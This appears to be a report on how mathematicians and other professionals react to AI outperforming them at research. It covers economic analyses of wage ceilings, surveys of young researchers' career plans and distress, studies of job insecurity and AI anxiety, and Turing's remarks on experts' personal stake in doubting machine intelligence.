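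Other mathematicians describe something closer to grief. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker reacts to OpenAI's announcement that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He calls the news "an indescribable loss". He quotes his colleague Josephine Yu, who feels that doing research means joining a conversation people have carried on for hundreds of years, and who expects machines talking to machines to dominate it from now on.

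At the congress, Steven Strogatz, a mathematician who co-hosts a science podcast, raised a question that he thought his colleagues were avoiding. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), a recording of the discussion, he supposed that machines would solve problems better than people, ask questions that people find interesting and explain the answers better than the best popular writers, and then asked, "Will it still be fun for us to do math?" Colleagues had told him that people would still have better taste in problems, but he thought this was true only in the short term.

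### Mathematicians who expect the work to change

Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the congress, and many were optimistic, at least about the near future. Yu Deng, who also won a Fields Medal there, expects people to come up with new theories while AI fills in technical details. As AI gets stronger, he says, mathematicians will redefine what counts as a technical detail. Jordan Ellenberg made the same argument in a 2014 book, saying that mathematicians stop calling something mathematics once a laptop can do it, and that they have always found harder problems.

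Ellenberg made an exception for machines that completely surpass human mental powers and end civilisation, which is close to the singularity scenario. Mathematicians could move on to other work after the calculator because it did only one kind, but they could not do so in the same way if a machine were better than them at every kind, including finding the next problem.

The optimists have mostly used AI to work on people's ideas. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student, pays $200 a month for an AI agent. He decides what a project is about and which methods to use, then tells the agent which papers to read and lets it fill in the details. Another mathematician got ChatGPT to construct an example he needed for a larger project. These cases support a forecast for the next few years. The interviewer concluded that the field would keep its basic structure if AI stopped improving now, but he did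 not expect it to stop.

Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, describes the change as a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", according to a column in the business newspaper Mint. He distinguishes producing a proof from checking it and from digesting it, or making sense of it in human terms. In a passage Baker quotes, he argues that mathematicians usually set problems because the effort to solve them develops the field. If a machine solves a problem too early, especially in a way nobody can follow, the field could be worse off.

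The evidence so far is mixed but fairly encouraging. After an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, about arrangements of points in the plane, people applied its ideas to another well-known problem within a week. When OpenAI announced an infinite structure that no finite one can approximate, two mathematicians whose earlier papers its proof had connected soon published a simpler proof that went further. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard told The Washington Post that the best models explain the easy parts of a proof at length and rush through the hard ones. But nobody has shown that this weakness will last, and machines may not always need people to build on their results.

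Tao's views may also have spread partly because of who he is. Coda Story quotes a researcher who says the social pressure to agree with him is "really strong". So when many mathematicians give similar answers, their forecasts are not entirely independent.

Etingof (2026), a mathematician at MIT, gives the most practical version of this position in *Use of AI in mathematical research*, a guide for beginners. He tells students to make the most of AI "in order to know more mathematics". They should try a problem before asking for help, ask for hints before full solutions, and use only what they can explain on the spot. He compares handing research over to a chatbot to putting a fine meal through a chewing machine before swallowing it.

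His first reason is that AI makes subtle mistakes. This reason will weaken as models improve, and he warns that his advice will go out of date quickly. His second reason is that the point is for the student to learn, do and enjoy mathematics. This reason would still apply if the machine were perfect, but it gives nobody else a reason to pay the student.

In the same guide, Paul Seidel comes closer to giving a reason to pay people. He says that solving a problem has always meant that the mathematical community has come to understand it. He compares a machine's proof to a message from an alien civilisation, which whoever publishes it has to explain. If understanding is the goal, someone will always have to understand the proofs, but a machine could take over the explaining, and people would then only be listening.

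Baker expects mathematicians to become curators and teachers of knowledge more than its main creators. He notes that most universities employ many mathematicians mainly because so many undergraduates take mathematics classes. He also argues that even the best AI will never solve some problems, and cites Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal proof. This is his weakest argument, because people may not be able to solve those problems either.

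The change could also cut off the supply of experts. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, explained on the congress panel that a good first research problem is to adapt a theorem to a slightly different situation. A student has to understand the theorem thoroughly to do this, but AI can now solve such problems too. If supervisors don't find a replacement for them, too few people may be left who can do the curating and teaching.

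### Those who welcome it

AI could free experts from the dull parts of their work. When Neckrasov wanted a tool from another area, he used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help. Now he can use AI to find the pages that matter. Etingof says researchers often skip calculations that would take too long, even when the results might be illuminating, and that AI makes these calculations fast enough to try.

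Drudgery is sometimes useful, however. Carl Friedrich Gauss compiled long tables of prime numbers by hand, and Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University suggests that without this work Gauss might never have noticed how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Kontorovich would still let AI take over such work. He wants to learn new mathematics every day, thinks theorems have only the value people give them, and hopes that AI will start a golden age.

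Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, supposed on the same panel that machines could both prove theorems and ask equally interesting questions. He said that when he arrived at graduate school, he met people much better at mathematics than he was, and decided he was happy to spend his life on it anyway. This is the best answer to Strogatz, because it doesn't depend on people being better than machines at anything.

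This view also comes from someone with a secure position, as Baker acknowledges. He finds AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career", but says that students and researchers without permanent jobs are understandably frightened. Knowledge for its own sake is a good reason to do mathematics in one's free time, but mathematics can only be a profession if someone pays for it.

### What an outclassed expert could earn

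Economists usually answer the fear that a superior machine would leave people without paid work by citing comparative advantage. Under this principle, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one has limited time.

Suppose an AI system drafts a contract in one minute and interviews a client in six. A lawyer needs an hour for either task and does it equally well. The machine is 60 times as fast at contracts and ten times as fast at interviews. But if the lawyer spends an hour on an interview, she frees six minutes of machine time, enough for six contracts, while drafting a contract frees only one minute. A firm that is short of machine time therefore gains by employing her for interviews.

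Her pay has a limit, though. If machine time costs $600 an hour and the machine can do the interview in six minutes, the interview costs $60, and no firm has a reason to pay her more than that for it.

| | Price of an hour of machine time | Cost of a contract by machine | Cost of an interview by machine, and so the lawyer's highest hourly pay | What an hour's pay buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $600 | $10 | $60 | 6 contracts |
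| Machine time becomes ten times cheaper | $60 | $1 | $6 | 6 contracts |
| The machine also becomes six times as fast at interviews | $60 | $1 | $1 | 1 contract |

Cheaper machine time cuts both the lawyer's pay and the price of contracts to a tenth. Whether she is poorer depends on her rent, food and other costs. If her rent stays the same, she has to work ten times as many hours to pay it. If the machine improves faster at interviews, the work she does best, than at other tasks, her pay also buys fewer contracts than before.

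Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works this out for a whole economy. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that machines can do all economically valuable work if they have enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. In the long run, a worker's wage is then at most

W = A × CEU

A is the value of a unit of compute, and CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the compute a machine needs to replace the worker at the task hardest for machines. For the lawyer, A × CEU is initially $600 × 0.1 hours, or $60.

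Restrepo shows that comparative advantage would not keep any important work exclusively for people, though many people think it would. The number of people is roughly fixed while compute grows, so an economy that reserved an essential task for people could not keep growing. Machines therefore end up doing some of every kind of "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy and advancing science. People can do this work too, but they earn only the value of the compute they save. Other work might stay entirely human because it isn't worth the compute. His examples include crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics. This work pays less than the value of the compute needed to do it, since machines would take it over if it paid more.

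The ceiling on researchers' pay could be very low. Chan and colleagues estimate a researcher's working day at 500,000 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, replacing the researcher would cost $5 a day, or between 50 cents and $50 across their range of uncertainty. As long as chips were scarce, companies would probably bid up the price of compute and raise the ceiling. Even so, a researcher could live on such pay only if machines had made most necessities much cheaper.

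Restrepo is more optimistic about workers as a group. He argues that total wages could not fall below their level before AI, because people could always set up a zone without it and produce as much as before. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or energy. The argument also doesn't apply to individual professions. Experts earn a premium while only they can do something that others need, and they lose it when machines can do the last such task. Their wages decline gradually if compute is scarce but can drop at once if it is plentiful. A software-driven intelligence explosion might start with scarce compute, but better software would let the same chips do more work, so the gradual phase could be short.

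He also finds that using AI for science speeds up growth without causing a singularity. This is weak evidence against a singularity, because his model assumes that compute grows at a set rate and that the compute each task needs eventually stops falling. The model leaves out the feedback that an intelligence explosion depends on.

Comparative advantage has a further weakness, which is that working with a person also takes machine time. The firm has to explain each case to the lawyer and check her notes. If this takes more than six minutes of machine time, the machine might as well do the interview, and nobody gains by hiring her at any wage. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss Restrepo's paper and mention a common comparison of people dealing with superhuman machines to ants dealing with people. Ants can do useful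 things, but people rarely trade with them because arranging it would take more effort than the help is worth. Most of OpenBrain's staff in *AI 2027* end up in a similar position.

Some customers might insist that a person do the work. Restrepo answers that enough compute could make up for any missing human touch, and asks whether anyone would deny a sick child far better treatment because a machine provided it. This is persuasive for medicine, but less so for things that people want because a person made them. Yu wouldn't buy an album of AI-generated songs from a favourite band, however good the songs were. Restrepo assumes that compute can replace all work, which overlooks such cases. They could keep some performers and artists employed, but probably not many lawyers.

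### Income, standing and purpose

These economic arguments are about income. If wages fell too low, governments could make up the difference, because the economy would be richer. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. Neither would restore experts' professional standing. A former surgeon might receive a generous public income, but other surgeons would no longer call her for advice.

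Mathematicians are already finding professional standing hard to preserve. Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, sees a consensus forming that journals should judge the mathematics and not how much of it AI produced. A published paper would then be weak evidence of its author's ability, although hiring and prize committees have long relied on publications for that purpose. Vakil's department has begun to interview applicants for graduate school to find out what they understand. Baker also expects universities to value good teaching and explanation more, which would give standing to different people.

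Chess is the usual example of a field in which people kept their standing after machines overtook them. Players still compete with one another, and a world champion is still famous. The comparison works for people who care about their rank among other people, but less well for someone who wants to be the first to know something. A profile in Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how a fierce desire to win has driven Tsimerman's career, from school competitions to his proofs. He could go on competing with other mathematicians, but a machine might already have the answer. Venkatesh's reply to Strogatz would help him only if he stopped caring about winning.

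Restrepo takes purpose to mean that others would miss one's work. Today, he writes, the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but in the world he describes "we would not be missed". A wage or public income would not change that. Baker's colleague Mohammad Ghomi compares the situation to a story by the poet Rumi, in which a poor man finds a puddle in the desert and carries the precious water to the caliph. The caliph fills his jug with gold and has someone show him the Tigris on the way home. The man has lost no income, but he has learned that nobody needed his water.

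But experts have always had other sources of purpose. If one number theorist stopped working today, the economy would not noticeably change, and number theorists mostly know this. Their purpose comes from understanding something and from the students and colleagues who share it. Venkatesh's argument and Etingof's advice both protect this kind of purpose, as long as people keep doing the work themselves. Venkatesh also warned, in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that mathematicians could lose their direct experience of understanding as they come to rely on AI. Doctors and engineers might find the change harder than number theorists, because much of their purpose depends on other people needing them.

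## How professionals who expect to be displaced react

Many of the best-known opinions about the future of expert work come from people with secure jobs. Graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after their doctorates) still have to decide whether to enter the profession. In September 2026, three young researchers in MIT's mathematics department began asking them about it.

### What young mathematicians reported

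Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, published answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions. They first surveyed MIT's graduate students, then opened a longer online form to everyone from September 17 to October 8. They asked colleagues at other universities to send it to their departments, and it also spread by word of mouth and conference group chats. About 85% of respondents were graduate students. Most worked in pure mathematics, and most were in the United States.

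OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution while the three were preparing to send out the survey. On October 6, after almost everyone had answered, the company released another 722 AI-generated papers, according to The Indian Express. The answers therefore don't reflect this larger shock.

The 70% in the table comes from the paper's text. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, reported the other percentages from the paper's charts.

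| Question | Worse | Better | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| chance of staying in academic mathematics, over the last couple of months | 70% lower | 9% higher | 266 |
| getting a tenure-track job (one that can become permanent) | 76% harder | 7% easier | 262 |
| motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more | 263 |
| using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it | 230 |

The last question was only for people who use AI in their research, so the 55% applies to those users and not to all young mathematicians. Asked how they would feel if AI solved a problem they had worked on, 86 of 264 people answered "very unhappy" and six answered "very happy".

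Many of the written comments are about being scooped, where someone else publishes a result first. One respondent's lab had agreed to work on its problems with little help from AI and described them to a visiting graduate student. The visitor then privately sent the head of the lab an AI-generated proof for one of the problems. Another respondent was "afraid to share my ongoing work with people, which I love doing". Someone else said that authors could no longer mention open problems in their papers, because a reader might give the problems to a machine.

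The comments can't show how common this reluctance is. None of the published multiple-choice questions covers it directly, and the paper prints only about half of the comments, chosen at random. But Kaneenika Sinha, a mathematician in Pune, described the same anxiety among Indian doctoral students to The Indian Express.

Many respondents use AI even though they dislike it. Of the 181 who said how they paid for a subscription, 62% paid for it themselves. One would prefer never to use AI in mathematics but felt pressure to keep up with people who did. Another was getting more done with AI's help but thought it might overtake them within about a year: "even though I get more things done now, I am much more pessimistic". Becoming more productive may have shown this person how much of their work a machine could do.

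Some were content. One had never cared much about making the discovery personally and wrote, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Another hoped that AI would end the pressure to publish constantly. A few had tried AI and found it almost useless for original research.

### What a volunteer sample can show

Nobody knows how many people received the survey, so its response rate is unknown, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. If people whose chance of staying had fallen were twice as likely as others to respond, their true share would be about 54% instead of 70%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 44%. But almost eight times as many respondents said their chance had fallen as said it had risen. The two groups could be equally common in reality only if the first was almost eight times as likely to respond as the second, which seems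 implausible.

The 70% also doesn't measure how far people's chances of staying fell, so a student whose chance went from 90% to 85% counts the same as one who has decided to leave. Intentions formed in a bad month may not lead to resignations.

The survey form may have prompted some worries. It listed concerns and asked people to tick any that worried them significantly. According to the Indian news outlet Aaj Tak, 69% feared that research funding would move from universities to private AI companies, and 59% doubted that mathematics would be a rewarding career in ten years. One respondent said they had never thought about AI's wider ethical problems, such as military contracts, until a question mentioned them. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an "informal temperature check" and warn that their own opinions may have influenced its questions and the groups they contacted.

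Professionals may also want to leave for reasons other than AI. *Before the Exodus?* describes a 2025 survey of 916 young biomedical scientists after the US government began changing how it funds science. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than said they would have given that answer six months earlier. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* reports that the survey team contacted more than 13,000 people, so the results cover only about 7% of them. The team also acknowledged that relying on people's memory of their earlier opinions was a weakness.

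The mathematicians' question about staying didn't mention a cause either, and most respondents worked in the same country. AI probably explains most of the answers, because the question came right after one about changing career plans "on account of AI" and covered only a couple of months. But the survey can't separate AI's effect from that of a job market one respondent already called depressing.

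### Other professions

The young researchers interviewed for *Do early career researchers consider AI as an opportunity or a threat?* (2026) saw AI as both a great opportunity and a serious challenge. The study, part of a long-running project called Harbingers, interviewed more than 60 people in six countries and many subjects in 2025. The interviewers asked over 50 questions, but none directly about job security, so the comments on careers come from answers to other questions. They used an AI tool, NotebookLM, for the first analysis and checked its report themselves.

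The interviewees expressed less worry than the mathematicians, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. The interviews took place about a year earlier, before AI had solved famous open problems, and people mention fewer worries when they aren't asked about them.

When Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers about automating AI research, six raised the loss of human relevance or employment. One professor said that companies would no longer need so many researchers, and added, "You become irrelevant." More of them, 17, worried that society would not adapt in time. The question was about risks in general, so others might have agreed that losing relevance or employment was a risk if the interviewer had suggested it.

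Software developers seem to like AI tools much more than the mathematicians do, judging by those who refused to work without AI in METR's experiment. Their refusal shows how useful they find the tools, but they may still expect AI to end their jobs, as the mathematician who was getting more done did.

Worry is also common outside research. Raconteur's *Living under the threat of an AI-related job carnage* cites KPMG research in which 52% of workers thought AI would harm their job security. That figure includes both people who expect to lose their jobs next year and people who vaguely feel that things will get worse, so it doesn't measure how many are in distress.

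### Today's tools or an expected explosion?

Hardly any of this research is about the singularity. A mathematician may be upset because a chatbot proved a lemma, because universities may hire fewer people, or because machines may soon outperform everyone at everything. These worries need different remedies, and the studies don't all cover the same worries.

| Study | What people were reacting to | What the researchers recorded |
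|---|---|---|
| Brandenberger and colleagues | current AI tools and the academic job market | answers to direct questions, plus comments |
| *Do early career researchers consider AI as an opportunity or a threat?* | AI in research generally | remarks that people volunteered |
| Field and colleagues | automated AI research and a possible intelligence explosion | which risks people raised, not how upset they were |
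| *Before the Exodus?* | changes to US science funding | career plans, now and as remembered |

Only the interviews with AI researchers cover an intelligence explosion, and they don't measure distress. The mathematicians' survey measures something closer to distress, but its multiple-choice questions don't cover whether respondents expect an intelligence explosion.

Some respondents brought up the singularity themselves. One compared worrying about the lives of mathematicians to "a dinosaur worrying about whether the incoming meteor's shadow" would spoil a trip to the beach. Another called concerns about mathematics "parochial", and a third found it hard to worry about whether the work would be rewarding in ten years when there might be no people left to do it. The prospect of a singularity made losing their profession seem less important to these respondents, so people who strongly fear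 the singularity don't necessarily have a strong fear of losing their jobs.

*Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a psychiatric review of the research, distinguishes anxiety about losing one's occupation and role from anxiety about a catastrophic future. The main questionnaire for measuring AI anxiety covers job displacement but has no separate part for anxiety about catastrophe. In one of the studies Jo reviews, older adults and retired people scored especially high. Most retired people have no job to lose, so a high score on such a questionnaire can't be assumed to reflect fear of displacement.

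### Why the prospect hurts

One explanation is what psychologists call professional identity threat, the sense that a change undermines the skills, status or purpose by which people define themselves at work. Jo describes a job as a source of identity, belonging and plans for the future as well as income, so the possibility of being replaced may make people feel that nobody needs them any more.

One mathematician had spent countless hours on papers written before AI and now felt that they were "cheapened", because a machine could probably reproduce many of them in one attempt. Another found it insulting to be asked by several professors to check AI-generated proofs, because this turned a collaborator into a "machine checker". Neither had lost any income. Young researchers may feel more threatened because they haven't yet established a reputation. One pointed out that nobody would fire a professor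 with 30 years of tenure, but asked how a hiring committee would recognise a good newcomer whose papers AI could replicate.

Established experts can feel the threat of displacement on behalf of their students. In an essay for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, a statistician writes that being unable to imagine a future in research for the people they mentor "gnawed at" them more than an unsolved problem could. Colleagues were sympathetic and concerned but showed little eagerness to act.

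These accounts are convincing as descriptions, but the measurements behind identity threat are weaker. Jo cites a study of 217 Romanian adults in which stress from AI-related technology was associated with anxiety and depression. That stress accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety and just under 10% of the variation in depression. The researchers surveyed participants only once, so anxious people may have found the technology more stressful. The study also measured stress from technology in general rather than threat to identity.

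#### Expecting to lose a job

There is much better evidence that expecting to lose a job is harmful, though most of it is not about AI. According to *Intolerance of Uncertainty and Fear of COVID-19*, a pooled analysis of 57 studies that followed people over time found that job insecurity contributes to mental health problems.

*Is an insecure job better for health than having no job at all?* compares insecure work with unemployment. In 24 comparisons of health outcomes, insecurity had a statistically significant link with health in 16, and unemployment also did in 16. These counts don't show that the two are equally harmful. In one of the studies, the effect of unemployment on general mental health was about twice that of insecurity. In another, insecure and unemployed people had the same average anxiety score.

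*Associations between COVID-19-related changes in the psychosocial work environment and mental health* found a similar pattern for anxiety during the pandemic. People whose jobs had become less secure were more likely to report rising anxiety, but not rising depression. The paper's explanation, which is plausible, is that depression often follows a loss, while anxiety is about something that may still happen. Actual job loss had no clear link with either, but too few people may have lost their jobs for the study to detect one.

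Job insecurity is clearly harmful, but it's probably not always as harmful as unemployment. In an often-cited study, researchers interviewed 6,781 Americans every two years from 1992 to 2006, asking how likely they thought they were to lose their jobs. They concluded that for workers aged 55 to 65, expecting to lose a job was as good a predictor of depression as losing one. *Fixed-term contract positions, unemployment and mental ill health*, a Danish study, calls the statistical significance of this finding spurious because the researchers chose their final model after looking at preliminary results.

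It also matters whether people know when the loss will come. *Mitigating Physiological Responses to Layoff Threat* distinguishes job insecurity from formal notice of a layoff. Someone with notice knows the date and can start looking for another job. A young mathematician doesn't know whether the profession will shrink in two years, in twenty or at all. Several respondents wrote that this uncertainty was the worst part, and one wished that institutions would give "guidance instead of platitudes". Baker also thinks that uncertainty creates the anxiety, although he believes some of the worries don't match reality.

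People may also grieve for a job they still have. *Pre-job loss grief reactions and work attachment among sick-listed employees* introduces a scale to measure this among Dutch employees on long-term sick leave, about two thirds of whom lose their jobs after two years. Mathematicians also speak of grief, and one respondent thought many colleagues were "grieving and adjusting" and would feel better with time.

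If expecting a loss is itself harmful, even wrong forecasts of a singularity can hurt people. A student who gives up a career because of a prediction has still lost it if the prediction proves wrong. This is a good reason for forecasters to state their uncertainty clearly, but not a reason to hide a forecast they believe, because people also need time to prepare.

#### Losing the struggle

Some experts value the difficulty of their work. One respondent who had used AI to solve several research questions was excited to understand the answers but missed the struggle, which they described as fun, rewarding and a way to deep understanding. Another compared an AI-generated proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks that you can cross, trusting every plank, without ever having touched the rock in the valley or knowing why the bridge had to be there. A student who let AI explain difficult passages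 wrote, "I genuinely feel this is making me stupider".

Experiments offer some support for that feeling. Grace Liu of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In one, 354 people solved 12 fraction problems, some people with an AI assistant and others without, then three more alone. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* reports that the people who had used AI got fewer of the last three right and skipped problems almost twice as often. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay didn't depend on results, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

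They repeated the experiment with 667 people, adding a test beforehand to make the groups more comparable. The AI users again did worse without the assistant, but the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, so the loss of skill is better established than the loss of persistence. The roughly 61% of AI users who mainly asked for answers did worst, though they had chosen how to use the assistant. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026) reports that each session lasted about 15 minutes.

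These experiments show that relying on supplied answers can quickly weaken unaided performance. However, they involved a few fraction problems, which are far simpler than doctoral-level work, and none of the participants was a professional losing a source of meaning. So far, only experts' own comments address whether years of such reliance would make their work feel empty.

### Is there an "AI replacement dysfunction"?

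McNamara and Thornton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)*, propose the term AIRD for the distress of people who face losing their work to AI. They describe it as an intense, persistent fear of job loss or obsolescence that often interferes with daily life, with symptoms such as insomnia, anxiety, hopelessness and a loss of professional identity. According to Futurism's *It Turns Out That Constantly Telling Workers They're About to Be Replaced*, McNamara, a psychology student at the University of Florida, coined the term after noticing a rise in layoffs that companies attributed to AI.

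McNamara and Thornton describe no patients in their paper. They predict what symptoms people will have and suggest treatments that already exist for other problems, such as cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia. They acknowledge that AIRD is not a formal diagnosis and that nobody has validated their questionnaire.

The questionnaire has five statements, each scored from 0 to 4. They cover worry about replacement, a feeling that one's skills are becoming obsolete, avoiding news about AI, trouble imagining a meaningful career, and distress about AI at work. A total of 10 or more "may indicate" a problem. A translator who has just lost most of her clients to machines could reasonably give the first two statements a 4 and the one about her career a 2, reaching 10 even if she is sleeping well and retraining as a nurse. None of the statements covers whether the person can still function, although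 McNamara and Thornton include trouble functioning in their description of the condition. A high score could therefore reflect either a disorder or an accurate view of one's prospects.

The cited evidence is also thin. McNamara and Thornton say that a 2025 study linked AI in the workplace to anxiety and depression. That study is probably the Romanian one, which measured stress from technology, not fear of replacement. They also claim that stress is common among workers whose jobs AI threatens, but they cite a 1999 paper that validated a questionnaire on mental disorders.

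*Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a broader review of research on AI and health at work, reports that fear of displacement can increase anxiety and depression and reduce job satisfaction. Jo treats AI anxiety as a source of stress that can worsen existing problems, not as an illness of its own, and says there is limited evidence that it causes psychiatric symptoms. Clinicians then have to judge whether a patient's fear is proportionate to the real risk. This is easy when a patient believes that a chatbot is following him, but hard when a mathematician expects machines to outclass her within a few years, because even experts cannot reliably predict how AI will develop.

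A new label could help patients if it prompted doctors to ask about work, but it could also make a labour market problem look like a fault in the worker. McNamara and Thornton try to avoid this by urging clinicians to campaign for retraining and better support as well.

### What people do about it

Some mathematicians are prepared to leave the field. One survey respondent would leave if mathematics didn't develop ways of living with AI, and another planned to ignore the problem for now but be ready to change careers. Moving early could give people more time to retrain, but the survey doesn't show where they would go. A software-driven intelligence explosion would also threaten many of the other professions open to them.

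Others specialise in what they think AI does badly. One respondent spent two weeks on a proof of a lemma, only for the proof to turn out wrong and AI to find a much shorter one immediately. They now leave technical proofs to AI and concentrate on concepts. Others plan to emphasise teaching or applied work, or choose problems that nobody has written about. Specialising is sensible if progress is gradual, but if AI improves quickly at every kind of work, specialists would have to keep changing their focus. Some respondents already expect AI to catch up with them on the larger questions too. Several also doubted that anyone would pay many people to explain machine-made proofs.

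Keeping work secret is another response. Brittany Straton, a psychologist Raconteur interviewed, says that workers who feel threatened may withdraw, resist new tools or hide what they know to protect their value. She calls these stress reactions rooted in "identity protection". The mathematicians who stop discussing their projects may have a simpler reason, since someone could give the problem to a machine. But if everyone stops discussing their work, students lose the conversations that many of them came for.

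Etingof recommends that beginners learn to use the tools, and a survey of physiotherapy and rehabilitation students gives this some support. In *Artificial intelligence literacy, rather than artificial intelligence anxiety*, students who understood AI better were more optimistic about their careers, while anxiety about AI had no such link with optimism. The researchers surveyed them only once, so optimistic students may have been keener to learn about AI. Physiotherapists also work with their hands, so they are a poor guide to professions in which AI can already do the central task.

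Some mathematicians want to resist AI. Tasmin, in *Mathematicians need to act*, described being shocked and then angry when OpenAI's Astra model proved the existence of a nonsofic group, and called on mathematicians not to work with AI companies for the foreseeable future. Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip* reports that students and senior colleagues at a conference in Utah approached its writer, a long-standing critic of the mechanisation of mathematics, to ask in effect how they could "join the resistance". Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) replies to such proposals that a field that cares about the applications of mathematics can't ignore discoveries made with AI, and that chess is thriving without having rejected computers.

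A person who boycotts AI alone mainly ends up with fewer publications. One respondent who avoids AI while learning to do research noted that students who use it have more papers, which may make them more attractive to employers. Another would follow strict limits on AI if the whole field agreed on them, but didn't want to fall behind alone. Shared rules might therefore limit AI use where individual refusal can't.

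Senior mathematicians have begun to organise. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports on an open letter from 25 leading mathematicians, who say that the rush to announce solutions leaves no time to explain them or credit earlier work. The letter followed June's Leiden Declaration, which was endorsed by the International Mathematical Union and gives recommendations to mathematicians, institutions and policymakers. Some young respondents were unimpressed. One was tired of "tenured professors pontificating about the value of mathematical understanding" and thought that such declarations did nothing to ease the next generation's anxiety. Respondents asked for more practical help, such as small research projects reserved for students even when AI could do them, and clear rules on how committees will judge papers written with AI.

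It's hard to say which of these responses works because the surveys asked people about their plans and feelings only once. Tracey Paxton, a workplace mental health specialist interviewed by Raconteur, says that employees' fear falls significantly when companies involve them early and use AI to support their work. Her claim is based on professional experience rather than a controlled comparison, but it fits the evidence that uncertainty is a large part of the harm. This approach would help only if the company's reassurances were true.

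A few people respond by moving into AI safety. Tsimerman told Understanding AI that he was using the publicity from his Fields Medal to direct people there. One survey respondent was considering the same move, but only if they became worried enough about the risk to human survival and believed they could make a difference. Unlike the other choices, this one responds to the expected intelligence explosion. It can give people a purpose but offers little job security, because companies are trying to automate AI safety research too.

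## Whether a personal stake distorts judgement of the singularity

The fear that makes some professionals plan to leave their field could make others refuse to believe that machines will ever match them. Critics of the sceptics say that experts dismiss the singularity because it threatens their work. Critics of the believers reply that many believers work for companies that profit from the belief. Both charges are about motives, so neither settles whether an opinion is right.

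### Turing on people with more to lose

In his 1947 *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* to the London Mathematical Society, Turing divided the people who would work with his planned computer into servants, who would feed it punched cards and repair it, and masters, who would write its programs. He expected the machine to take over both jobs. Once a master's technique became routine, someone could program the machine to carry it out alone.

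But the masters might not want to write that program. In that case, Turing said, they would surround their work "with mystery and make excuses, couched in well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion. He said this "may happen", and he thought such a reaction was a very real danger.

Turing was talking about programmers, whom he called "masters", when the occupation barely existed. In his account, they obscure their work because they know a machine could take it over. He accuses them of obstruction, but they may judge the technology perfectly well.

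In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", Alan Turing listed five reasons why people assumed that machines could not be intelligent. The first was an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, which he found as common among intellectuals as among other people, since "they have more to lose". He called this objection purely emotional and doubted that argument would change anyone's mind, though he thought that building the machines probably would.

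In his paper on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) described a "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope and believe they are impossible. He wrote that people rarely put it so openly, but that it affects "most of us who think about it at all". He expected the feeling to be strong in intellectuals because they value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought the objection didn't need refuting and that its holders needed consolation, which he suggested they look for in the transmigration of souls.

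Turing gave no evidence that intellectuals were especially prone to letting a personal stake distort their judgement, and he was discussing whether machines could think, not whether they would set off an intelligence explosion. He also answered harder objections on their merits in the same paper, including the argument from Gödel's theorem, rather than using this charge to avoid them. He suggested that much of the doubt arises because people have seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose, and conclude that all machines must be like that. Someone who reasoned this way would underestimate computers even with no personal stake.

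In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász says that his colleagues understandably fear for their jobs, as he does, but that their public statements often conflate this fear with the aims of mathematical research. His criticism concerns their values. A mathematician might exaggerate the importance of slow human contemplation to protect a job and still forecast AI's abilities accurately.

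### What AI researchers believe, and where they work

The most direct evidence on stakes and beliefs comes from Field and colleagues, who interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

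The groups differed over how hard automation would be to achieve. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to it through steady improvements. The academics' answers varied more, and several expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Former company researchers had mixed views. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company scientist expected change to be gradual and easy to observe.

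The sample can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. If nobody who declined shared the concern about automated research, 11% of those invited would hold it, and if all of them did, 97% would. Seven participants came from a search for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten came through personal contacts and recommendations, partly from a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. Anthropic's Claude sorted the answers into categories for the charts. Even so, the difference between companies and universities fits what the participants said about their own colleagues.

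Field and colleagues report several explanations for the difference, and only some of them involve bias.

Company researchers may simply know more. One said that people inside the companies remember what systems could do two and four years earlier, and remember the arguments that progress would stop, which "just turned out to be false". Another found it ironic that academics seemed less aware of what was happening than some politicians.

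The companies may also attract people who already believe. Participants described "deep believers" leaving universities to join them. A survey of company staff could therefore find many believers even if working there changed nobody's mind.

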